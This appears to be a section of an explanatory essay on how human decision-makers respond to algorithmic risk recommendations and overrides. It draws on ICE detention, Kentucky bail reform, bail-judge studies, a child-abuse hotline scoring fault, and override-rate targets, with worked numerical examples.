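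Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimated the effect with a method called regression discontinuity in time. The idea is to compare decisions just before and just after a sudden change, when the people under arrest and the officers should be much the same. In its simplest form, the researcher fits a straight line to the decisions on each side of the date:

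*y* = *α* + *β*₁*t* + *τD* + *β*₂*tD* + error.

Here *y* is 1 if ICE releases the person and 0 if it does not, *t* is the number of days since the change (negative for earlier days), and *D* is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The slopes *β*₁ (before the change) and *β*₁ + *β*₂ (after it) allow for gradual trends. The effect is *τ*, the gap between the two lines on the day of the change.

Suppose the release rate falls gradually from 14% in January to 10% in early June, drops to 5% overnight, and then falls gradually to 3% by November. The average is 12% before the change and 4% after it, a difference of eight percentage points. The estimated effect is five points, because the other three come from a decline that was already under way.

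*Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), a statement for a lawsuit, uses records from ICE's New York office to show that about 29% of people received release or bond before the June 2017 change and under 2% afterwards. But most of that fall happened earlier. The share detained without bond rose from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015, the year the tool stopped recommending bond there. ICE also handled half as many cases in New York in 2015 as in 2014, so the mix of people may have changed.

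In the 2025 study, which separates the sudden change from such trends, the chance of release, including release on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now recommended detaining people it would previously have recommended releasing. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release.

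Before the change, Hausman found, officers had overridden well over half of release recommendations and almost no detention recommendations. The one-third rate for release in the inspector general's table comes from the tool's first 17 months. With such different rates, a pooled override rate can move in a misleading direction. Consider 1,000 hypothetical cases without referrals:

| | Before | After |
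|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to release | 100 | 0 |
| Overridden | 60 (60%) | – |
| Recommendations to detain | 900 | 1,000 |
| Overridden | 18 (2%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pooled override rate | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| People released | 58 | 30 |

Officers become more willing to reject a recommendation to detain, yet the pooled override rate falls by more than half. It falls only because the tool no longer recommends release, which was the recommendation officers rejected most often. Releases nearly halve at the same time.

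### Separating the software from the orders

Hausman's estimate would include the effect of anything else that changed on the same day, such as an instruction from managers to release fewer people. ICE also changed several parts of the tool at once, so Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of new flight-risk scores. The study therefore isolates the influence of a recommendation less cleanly than research on bail in Kentucky does.

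The cut in referrals could also account for much of the effect. In 2012 and 2013, 58% of the people for whom the tool made no recommendation received bond or release, compared with 2% of those it recommended for detention. If the 2017 change moved 10 in every 100 cases from referral to "detain", and the chance of release or bond was 30% in referred cases and 3% in "detain" cases, that alone would lower the release rate by 2.7 percentage points, about half of the effect Hausman found.

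Automation bias is a poor explanation for ICE's decisions to detain people when the tool made no recommendation. In 2018 the New York office handled 163 people whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk. The tool left 144 of these cases to supervisors. ICE released only five of the 163, so supervisors must have chosen detention in at least 139 cases without a recommendation to detain.

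ICE's New York office had also become stricter before the software changed. It released 42% of people with two low ratings in 2016, but only 20% (31 of 155) from January to 5 June 2017, although the tool still recommended release for 148 of the 155. After the change, it released 3%. These are small numbers from one office, but they suggest that officers were responding to the new administration's policy as well as to the tool.

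Researchers disagree about whether the changed recommendations or the officers' own conduct mattered more in New York. In the declaration, Hausman wrote that the changed recommendations had precipitated the changed decisions. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* places more blame on officers, arguing that they had manipulated the tool and subjected low-risk people to blanket detention. Releases were falling before June 2017, which supports the paper's view, but they also dropped suddenly nationwide on the date of the change, which supports Hausman's. Officers may also have interpreted the change as a message about what their superiors wanted, in which case the software influenced them mainly by conveying an order.

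Hausman suggests that officers almost never overrode detention recommendations because they may have lacked independence. Hausman knows of no court where judges override such recommendations so rarely. In Dane County, for example, the judge overrode nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. If ICE officers were mainly obeying their superiors, protecting officers who released people might have changed more decisions than warnings about computer errors.

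A New York judge who heard a challenge to ICE's detention practices in 2020 said it "really does not make a difference" whether the tool, the arresting officers or their supervisor had produced the change, because ICE had given no recent explanation for it. The Daily Beast's *Is ICE’s ‘Risk Tool’ Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?* reports that the judge barred the New York office from using any stricter evaluation it might have adopted in June 2017.

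### Use of the tool since then

ICE was still using the tool in 2023, though unevenly. According to a summary in HSToday, a trade publication, a June 2024 inspector general report found that officers had skipped the assessment for 43% of detained people in fiscal year 2022 and 33% in 2023. Officers in Newark and New York completed it for everyone in 2023, but those in Denver completed it for only a quarter. The office responsible for overseeing the tool had disbanded in January 2017, five months before ICE removed the release recommendation, and ICE had not assigned the job to another office.

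Over the two years, ICE released 11,754 (3.5%) of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended for detention. ICE completed about 338,000 assessments in that time, so the tool apparently recommended detention for almost everyone, if the two counts cover the same people. The inspector general checked a sample of 266 releases and found that staff had not sufficiently justified 71% of them. Some of these releases may have been mistakes, but the records didn't have enough detail to tell.

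It is unclear whether officers still use the tool in 2026. The inspector general has closed a recommendation that ICE adopt a formal policy for it, which suggests that ICE did not abandon it immediately after the 2024 report. A later policy left far fewer decisions for the tool to influence. In July 2025, ICE's acting director told staff that immigrants who had entered the country between official border crossings must stay in detention, without a bond hearing, until their cases ended. More than 300 judges had rejected that policy by February 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Jayapal, 2026). Where ICE still applies the policy, officers would follow nearly every recommendation to detain these immigrants, but they would have to detain them even if the tool recommended release.

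## Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky's bail reform of June 2011 separates the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction more cleanly than ICE's change did. Judges there already had risk levels calculated by a formula. A new state law left the formula unchanged but added a recommendation to release people at low or moderate risk without money bail, a sum that a defendant has to pay to leave jail.

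### A decision made by phone

Kentucky judges usually made the first bail decision by phone. Within 24 hours of a person's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer employed by the court interviewed the person, calculated a risk score and phoned a judge. The judge heard about the defendant and the alleged offence, then decided within a few minutes.

The score came from 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and an earlier conviction for a violent crime added one. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and the officer gave the judge only the risk level.

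The law, which took effect on 8 June 2011, required officers and judges to discuss the risk level in these calls, a step that had been optional. It also added a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, while those at high risk received no recommendation. To override the recommendation, a judge had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

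The legislature set the threshold much higher than existing practice implied. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculated that matching the judges' past decisions would have meant recommending release for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

### Comparing cases with and without a recommendation

If judges became more lenient in low and moderate cases after June 2011, something other than the recommendation might have been responsible. Albright therefore used high-risk cases as a comparison group, in a method called differences-in-differences:

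effect = (change in low and moderate cases) − (change in high-risk cases).

If release without money bail rises from 31% to 48% in low and moderate-risk cases, and from 16% to 18% in high-risk cases, the estimated effect of the law is 17 − 2 = 15 percentage points. The method assumes that the release rates of both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

Albright applied it to more than 130,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The study excluded many minor offences because the same law directed police to issue citations for them instead of making arrests, which could have changed the mix of people in jail. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of roughly 50%. The two groups had not been diverging before the law, but this check is limited because the data cover less than three months of that period.

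Leniency increased at every score that came with a recommendation. It rose 14.8 percentage points from a base of 60% at a score of 0, and 10.1 points from a base of only 18% at 13, the highest moderate score.

These figures also imply that judges overrode about half of the recommendations. Because judges had rarely been lenient before, the recommendations could still change many decisions, as the default of 10 tablets did in the Bronx.

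### Defendants just above and below the threshold

The second method compares people with nearly identical scores. After June 2011, defendants with 13 points had a recommendation for release, but those with 14 did not. But the officer also described the first group as "moderate" risk and the second as "high" risk, and the share with an earlier felony conviction jumped from around 40% to 60% between the two scores.

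Both of these differences existed before the law, when neither defendant had a recommendation. Albright therefore subtracted the gap in leniency before the law from the gap after it, a method called differences-in-discontinuities. The table shows these gaps in percentage points, and the gaps at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the law recommended release on both sides.

| Boundary | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
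|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Among defendants with a risk score of 14, judges released 16% without money bail, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%. Some of that increase might come from the risk levels rather than the recommendation, because the law made judges hear the levels in every case. If judges had not always heard them before the law, the earlier gap would understate the levels' effect, and the estimated effect of the recommendation would be too large.

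The lower boundary helps to measure this problem because only the label changes there. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges used the levels in about 80% (7.9/9.9) of the earlier cases.

Let *L* be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" near the upper boundary, and *R* the effect of the recommendation itself. The law newly introduced the label in about 20% of cases, so

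*R* = 6.2 − 0.2*L*.

The earlier gap of 6.5 points included 80% of *L*, so *L* is at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. *R* therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30–40% increase in leniency for these marginal cases.

The range is less certain than it looks because its calculation assumes the 80% figure is exact, and that figure depends on a 2.0-point difference that was not statistically significant. If judges had used the levels in only half of the earlier cases, the same calculation would put the lower end of the range at about zero.

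Albright's other check, which does not depend on that figure, covers people accused of misdemeanours (less serious crimes) who had a risk score of zero. They had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates, so the label "low risk" would have given a judge almost no new information. Judges had already released 66% of them without money bail, and the share still rose by about 15 percentage points. This is the better evidence that the recommendation influenced judges separately from the prediction.

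As further evidence that recommendations influence judges, Albright cites research from 2012 on older, simpler sentencing guidelines. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and these mistakes shifted judges' sentences in the direction of the error.

### Sharing the blame for a bad release

Albright proposes that the recommendation changed judges' incentives. Information about risk alone should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a judge who releases someone without money bail may face public anger if that person commits a crime. Jailing someone who would have behaved well rarely causes such anger, since nobody can observe what the person would have done. After June 2011, a judge who followed the recommendation could blame the legislature if the person released committed a crime.

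Suppose that detaining someone costs the judge 3, in whatever units measure reputation and conscience, and a release that goes wrong costs 10. If the risk of a bad outcome is *p*, release has an expected cost of 10*p*. The judge releases the defendant when

10*p* < 3, or *p* < 30%.

Now suppose an official recommendation to release reduces the cost of a bad release from 10 to 6. The judge releases when 6*p* < 3, so the cut-off becomes 50%. The judge now releases a defendant with a 40% risk instead of jailing them, although the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

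If 200 of the judge's 1,000 defendants have risks between 30% and 50%, averaging 40%, the judge releases 200 more people. About 80 of them will miss court or face a new arrest. This is an improvement only if those 80 do less harm than jailing all 200 would.

The calculation assumes that everyone the judge does not release stays in jail, but some people can pay money bail. In Albright's model, judges take no blame if someone who paid commits a crime, because they were visibly strict. If half of those given money bail pay it, the judge's expected loss from setting it falls from 3 to 1.5. The cut-offs are then 15% without the recommendation and 25% with it.

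A recommendation to detain could discourage judges from releasing someone, because a release that went badly would be harder to defend. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. In New York, judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

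These examples are anecdotal, and the Kentucky results could also have other causes. Some judges may have felt a duty to follow the legislature, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The recommendation may also have changed their beliefs about risk. The word "moderate" does not specify a probability, so a judge who learned that the state considered moderate-risk people safe to release might have concluded that their risk was lower than it sounded.

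### Recommendations as reference points

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this kind of pressure more generally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They suggest that a recommendation acts as a reference point against which people measure the results of their own choice. Psychologists have found that people weigh losses relative to a reference point more heavily than equal gains. A judge who rejects "detain" and turns out to be wrong will compare the result with the harmless outcome of following the advice. Fear of an audit or a lawsuit can have the same effect.

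In the model, detention is costly only if the person would have behaved well. Let *c*₁ be the cost of such a needless detention and *c*₂ the cost of a bad release. Without a recommendation, a judge releases the defendant if the risk is no higher than

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

A judge who rejects a recommendation and turns out to be wrong faces an additional penalty, Δ. After a recommendation to detain, the penalty applies to bad releases, so the cut-off for detention falls to *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ). If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 1 and Δ is 2, the cut-off falls from 50% to 25%.

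The penalty makes judges ignore some of what they know. In an example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the computer and the judge each have a private signal between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The computer's signal could come from court records, and the judge's from how the defendant answers questions. The defendant misbehaves if the two signals add up to 1 or more, and the computer recommends detention if its signal is above 0.5.

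With the costs above, the example works as follows:

1. The judge sees "detain" and knows that the computer's signal is somewhere between 0.5 and 1. If the judge's own signal is 0.2, the defendant misbehaves only if the computer's signal is at least 0.8, which has a probability of 40%. In general, the risk is twice the judge's signal, up to 100%.
2. Without a penalty, the judge releases when the risk is at most 50%, which means a signal of 0.25 or less. Out of 1,000 people with a recommendation to detain, the judge releases 250.
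3. With the penalty, the judge releases only when the signal is 0.125 or less, which is 125 people.
4. The judge now detains the other 125. About 78 of them would have behaved well and 47 would not, so the penalty leads to about 31 more mistakes than it prevents.

The judge had information that favoured releasing these 125 people, but it no longer affected the decision. The recommendation still reduces the judge's mistakes overall, from 25% of cases without it to about 14% with it. The lower figure includes cases with a recommendation to release, where no penalty applies. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings, any recommendation can be worse than none. The danger is greatest in hard cases, where a mistake is likely whatever the judge does and agreeing with the computer becomes the main consideration.

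They propose several ways to reduce the damage:

- The designer can give the recommendation that people are most afraid to reject less often. If judges are too reluctant to override "detain", the computer should recommend release in some cases where it would otherwise have recommended detention.
- The computer can answer "don't know" when it is unsure. This tells the judge that the risk is in the middle and removes the penalty for disagreeing. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if a neutral answer brings no penalty, some rule of this kind does at least as well as either the person or the computer alone.
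- If people see a score and treat it as an implied recommendation, the designer can withhold scores near the middle of the range. This would harm a judge who felt no pressure to agree, because it removes information. For a judge who does feel pressure, the gain in independence can outweigh the loss.

The model also implies that a judge who already has the computer's full risk score should not also get an explicit recommendation, which would add pressure but no information. This assumes that judges and the designer agree on how bad each mistake is, so it may not apply to Kentucky, where the legislature evidently wanted more leniency than the judges did. If a bad release does 6 units of harm, and judges treat it as 10 because they fear losing an election, a recommendation that leads them to treat it as 6 corrects their incentives. If the true harm is 10, the same recommendation makes their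 decisions worse.

### Judges' return to earlier habits

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, analysed more than a million Kentucky criminal cases and found that the effects of the 2011 law faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people whom judges released without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared.

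The initial rise fits Albright's estimate. An increase of 15 points in the 90% of cases with a recommendation, and none in the rest, would raise the overall share by 13.5 points. But Albright's data end in June 2013, so they don't cover judges' later decisions. In July 2013, Kentucky replaced its risk tool with the Public Safety Assessment, which Dane County also uses. This change may have contributed to the later decline.

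It is unclear why the influence faded. If judges first became lenient because the law gave them political cover, that cover may have weakened as the reform became less recent. Judges may also have found that they could override the recommendation with a few words on the phone and face no consequences. An official monthly count of overrides would have revealed the change much sooner than a study published seven years after the law.

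Stevenson also found that the law changed bail decisions considerably but only slightly increased the number of people released before trial. Some people who no longer had to pay would have paid and gone home anyway. If judges drop money bail for 13 more defendants in every 100, and eight of them could have afforded it, the law saves those eight money but only five more people leave jail. Judges could also reconsider bail after 24 hours for people who had not paid, which would further reduce the law's effect on releases.

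Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial both increased, so the state did not release more people without any increase in crime, as advocates of risk assessment often hope to do. This does not show that the recommendations were mistaken, since any policy that releases more people gives more of them a chance to miss court.

### Differences between judges and racial gaps

The recommendation was the same for all defendants with a given score, wherever the case was heard. If all judges had followed it, defendants with the same score would have had the same outcome. In a 2024 version of the study, Albright found that the law instead created a gap in outcomes between white and Black defendants with identical scores. The 2025 version does not include this analysis.

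Among defendants with low or moderate scores, judges released about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants without money bail before the law. The recommendation raised that share by an estimated 17.5 percentage points for white defendants, almost twice the 9.4-point estimate for Black defendants.

Black defendants had somewhat higher risk scores on average. If judges had followed every recommendation and required money bail in every high-risk case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to go free without paying. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 percentage points, so the judges' overrides widened it.

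Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from which judges responded to it. When Albright let the estimated effect vary by judge, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. More than half of Kentucky's counties had fewer than 5% Black defendants, while a handful had more than 30%. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher increased their leniency by about 4 points less.

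A gap can therefore grow even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Consider two judges with 1,000 defendants each:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Rise in lenient decisions for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 50 | 950 | 20 points |
| Judge B | 400 | 600 | 5 points |

Across both courts, the rise is 14.2 points for white defendants and 6.7 points for Black defendants, because most of the Black defendants appear before the judge who changed less. Checking each court separately would show no discrimination.

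Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether the county was rural, so rural judges may have responded more for reasons unrelated to race.

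## Whether human overrides correct an algorithm's mistakes

Kentucky's judges overrode about half of the recommendations they received, while Polish caseworkers overrode fewer than one in 25. These rates don't measure whether the overrides improved decisions. People who see human review as a safeguard tend to take a low override rate as a sign that staff have stopped checking, and they want more overrides. Others think algorithms usually predict better than people, so they expect most overrides to make decisions worse. Whether overrides help depends on which recommendations people reject.

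### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two welfare offices each handle 1,000 applications. In both, the program gives 80 wrong recommendations and the clerks override 50 recommendations. In Office A, all 50 of the overridden recommendations are wrong. In Office B, the clerks choose which recommendations to override at random, so only about four of the 50 (8%) are wrong.

| | Office A | Office B |
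|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations that clerks correct | 50 | 4 |
| Right recommendations that clerks overturn | 0 | 46 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 30 | 122 |

Without overrides, each office would have made 80 wrong decisions. The clerks' overrides cut that number by more than half in Office A but raised it by about half in Office B.

If clerks override *n* recommendations and a share *q* of them were wrong, the number of wrong decisions changes by

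*n*(1 − *q*) − *nq* = *n*(1 − 2*q*).

Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them reverse wrong recommendations. The threshold changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a hotline worker considers it nine times as bad to ignore an abused child as to investigate a family needlessly. The worker should override a "don't investigate" recommendation whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. These overrides could be worth making even if most of them turn out to be unnecessary.

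### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

The strongest evidence against overriding algorithms more often comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). The paper analyses 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants.

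Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. They still responded to the recommendations. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from "release" to "detain".

Harsh overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody sees how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Assuming either that all of them would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly only narrows the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to between 0% and 98%.

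Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using differences between judges. Cases reached the judges on each shift almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The method works as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Take the defendants with risk scores up to some cut-off, who make up 80% of all defendants. Within this group, judges who release 80% see misconduct among 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it among 13%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 14%.
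2. An algorithm that released everyone up to the cut-off would therefore release 80% of all defendants, and about 14% of them would commit misconduct.
3. Compare the algorithm with a judge who also releases 80% of all defendants. If 17% of the people this judge releases commit misconduct, the judge does three percentage points worse.

The comparison holds the release rate fixed, so it measures only how well a judge chose whom to release. It does not penalise the judge for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

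By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that share has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The estimates have a surprising implication. About 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, but Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the misconduct rate *x* among the other 17% would have to satisfy

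0.83 × 15.9 + 0.17*x* = 14.7,

which gives about 9%. The people in jail would have been safer to release than the people who went free. But the standard error of one point in the 14.7% figure becomes about six points in *x*, so this is weak evidence that judges detained the wrong people as a group. Releasing everyone would also have increased the number of defendants who committed misconduct, from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100, even though the rate among released people fell.

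Several checks make the main result less dependent on any single assumption. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumed the best case for the judges, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Counting only missed court dates, or only new crimes, gave similar results. At least 74% of judges did worse in every group of defendants they examined, including groups by race, age and seriousness of the charge.

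The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is reasonable to evaluate them on that. But the study counts people who could not pay money bail as detained. If a judge set bail at $5,000 expecting the defendant to pay, and the defendant could not, the study records a decision to detain. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be about what defendants could pay rather than their risk of misconduct.

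### What the better judges did differently

The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and at similar risk scores. They also had similar experience and political affiliations. Police work was the only background characteristic that clearly mattered. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the more accurate judges.

To find out where the difference came from, Angelova and colleagues trained one model for each group of judges to imitate their decisions from the information the algorithm used. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model trained on their decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs. The groups therefore seem to have differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked.

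The less accurate judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. They set money bail less often and required drug or alcohol treatment more often.

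Unrelated cases also seemed to affect the less accurate judges. In the four shifts after they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The more accurate judges' rate barely changed after such cases. The standard error was 2.2 points for each group, so the gap between them is only borderline evidence of a real difference.

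A court could not easily use these results to decide which judges to trust, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. Even the "better" group consisted of judges who could not be shown with 90% certainty to do worse than the algorithm. Performance did persist, though, and a judge whose early cases predicted a misconduct rate one point worse than the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points worse in later cases.

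### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff notice a computer's mistakes in real cases. Workers at the county's hotline decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that a child will be taken into care or reported again. When the score for the risk of being taken into care reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory" recommendation to investigate, but workers could reject it with a supervisor's approval.

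The fault made some database searches return zero, so the tool missed parts of some families' histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including the period before the tool was introduced. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

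Workers investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those given the label by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labeled reports was larger than nine points.

Workers still followed more than half of the mistaken recommendations, but the label may not have misled them each time. They investigated about 45% of all reports, so they would have investigated some of these anyway. Most faulty scores were also close to the correct ones, and a family scored 18 instead of 17 might well have needed a visit.

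The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When a report should have had the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed risk of care was more than 12 points too low.

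These choices also seem to have led the county to families who needed help. Among the investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But the selective labels problem remains, because nobody knows what visits to the families who weren't investigated would have found.

The tool did influence the workers. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed about the same. The workers had changed which families they investigated, though they didn't follow every score.

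De-Arteaga and colleagues treat a score as wrong if it differs from what the tool should have displayed. The errors that workers caught therefore came from faulty inputs, and these are easier to catch than a correctly calculated score that is wrong about a child. The workers could look up the family's real history in the county's database, and had learned to do so before the tool existed. Workers hired after the tool was introduced may not develop the same habit. The study covers only one county, and its design could not establish which of these conditions mattered.

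### Judge, algorithm and both together

The Dane County bail trial lets researchers compare a judge alone, a judge with recommendations, and the tool alone. The recommendations did not make the judge significantly more accurate overall, and Ben-Michael and colleagues did not find that the judge's overrides were reliably correct for any kind of recommendation.

No defendant in the trial had a decision from the tool alone, but the judge's decisions without the tool still allow a comparison. The 943 hearings without a recommendation contain three kinds of case:

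- In 659 cases, the judge and the tool chose the same action, so they were right or wrong together.
- In 195 cases, the judge chose a signature bond and the tool would have chosen cash bail. The court could see how these people behaved on a signature bond.
- In 89 cases, the judge chose cash bail and the tool would have chosen a signature bond. How these people would have behaved on one is unknown.

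Suppose that a quarter of the 195 people were arrested for a new crime, about the rate in the whole trial. The judge would have been right about 146 of them and the tool about 49, a lead of 97. The judge's lead would shrink to eight if the tool was right about all 89 unknown cases, and grow to 186 if it was wrong about all of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this reasoning, which also uses the hearings with recommendations to narrow the range.

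In one study, the tool alone would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. For new crimes, the judge's decisions were significantly better than the tool's if a needless cash bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest. At lower ratios the result was unclear, and the tool was not significantly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each person, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge.

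This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm the same release rate as each judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's own threshold, which would have imposed cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. The tool might have done better with the same scores and a more lenient threshold.

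The Dane County tool may also have been weaker. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found that people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail tools in general have limited accuracy. *Man and machine* cites a review of six of them, in which a person who later missed court or was arrested had a higher score than one who did not about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

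In the final data, 28% of people were arrested again when the recommendation was available and 27% when it was not. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bail itself may have made little difference, because only about 5% of people seemed to behave better under stricter terms. If so, even perfect predictions would have prevented few crimes.

An override can therefore be right even when the risk score is accurate. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of missing court without cash bail. Bail would reduce the first defendant's risk to 10% but the second's only to 39%. A judge who rejects a cash bail recommendation for the second defendant gives up a reduction of just one percentage point, yet both defendants have the same risk score. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose scores that also account for what would happen if the judge intervened.

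### Knowledge that the algorithm lacks

The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything useful beyond the report. College advisers, by contrast, can spend years getting to know a student.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a trial at Georgia State University in which five advisers used a system that flagged struggling students. The advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting careers advice. Students in the programme earned higher grades and were more likely to graduate than students with ordinary advising.

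The researchers looked for signs that advisers knew something the data did not contain. They compared students who looked alike in the data and checked whether those for whom an adviser took a particular action had different results later. Results differed for five kinds of action, which made up about two-thirds of all the actions advisers took. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans.

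Passing the test does not prove expertise. If free tutoring raises grades, students who received it would do better than similar students who did not, even if advisers had offered it at random. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge this, and prove that such records alone cannot establish expertise. They also did not have the risk scores that advisers had seen, so the study concerns human judgement alongside an algorithm rather than overrides.

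Businesses provide clearer examples of when staff know more than an algorithm. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71% of a program's recommendations and profitability fell by 5.77%. But their overrides raised profitability for products with growing sales, for which the program had little past data. At a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, a program that recommended box sizes did not account for goods that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use smaller boxes than it recommended. The company changed the recommendations that workers were likely to reject, which cut overrides by 19% and packing time by 4.5%.

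Overrides are riskier when each decision is part of a longer plan. A program might recommend delaying a routine treatment because its plan calls for a stronger one next week. A doctor who accepts the delay but rejects the stronger treatment leaves the patient with neither. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare overrides can make this mix of decisions far worse than either the program's plan or the person's usual practice, though in other cases the mix is better than both.

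People also need to find out when they were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that seeing the correct answer after each case helps people judge both their own accuracy and the AI's. Bail judges can get this feedback only about people they release, so a judge who detains too many could do so for years without seeing evidence of a mistake.

### Targets for the override rate

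An institution could set a minimum override rate to keep staff from accepting every recommendation. Suppose both welfare offices must now override at least 10% of recommendations. Office A can correct all 80 wrong recommendations, but has to overturn 20 right ones to reach the target. Its wrong decisions fall from 30 to 20. Office B, still choosing at random, corrects eight wrong recommendations and overturns 92 right ones, so its wrong decisions rise from 122 to 164.

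A maximum of 3% would have the opposite effects. Office A would make 50 wrong decisions instead of 30, and Office B about 105 instead of 122. A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell which of the two targets would help.

A minimum override rate could help where staff recognise mistakes but are afraid to act on them, as some Polish caseworkers were, by making overrides a normal part of the job. But staff could also meet it by overriding recommendations in cases where little is at stake. The minimum would become harmful if the program improved. If only 20 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a 5% minimum would force staff to override 50, including at least 30 that were right.

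Some evidence supports limiting overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who often overrode a job test hired worse employees. In their own study, however, accurate and inaccurate judges overrode at similar rates, so a limit would have restricted both.

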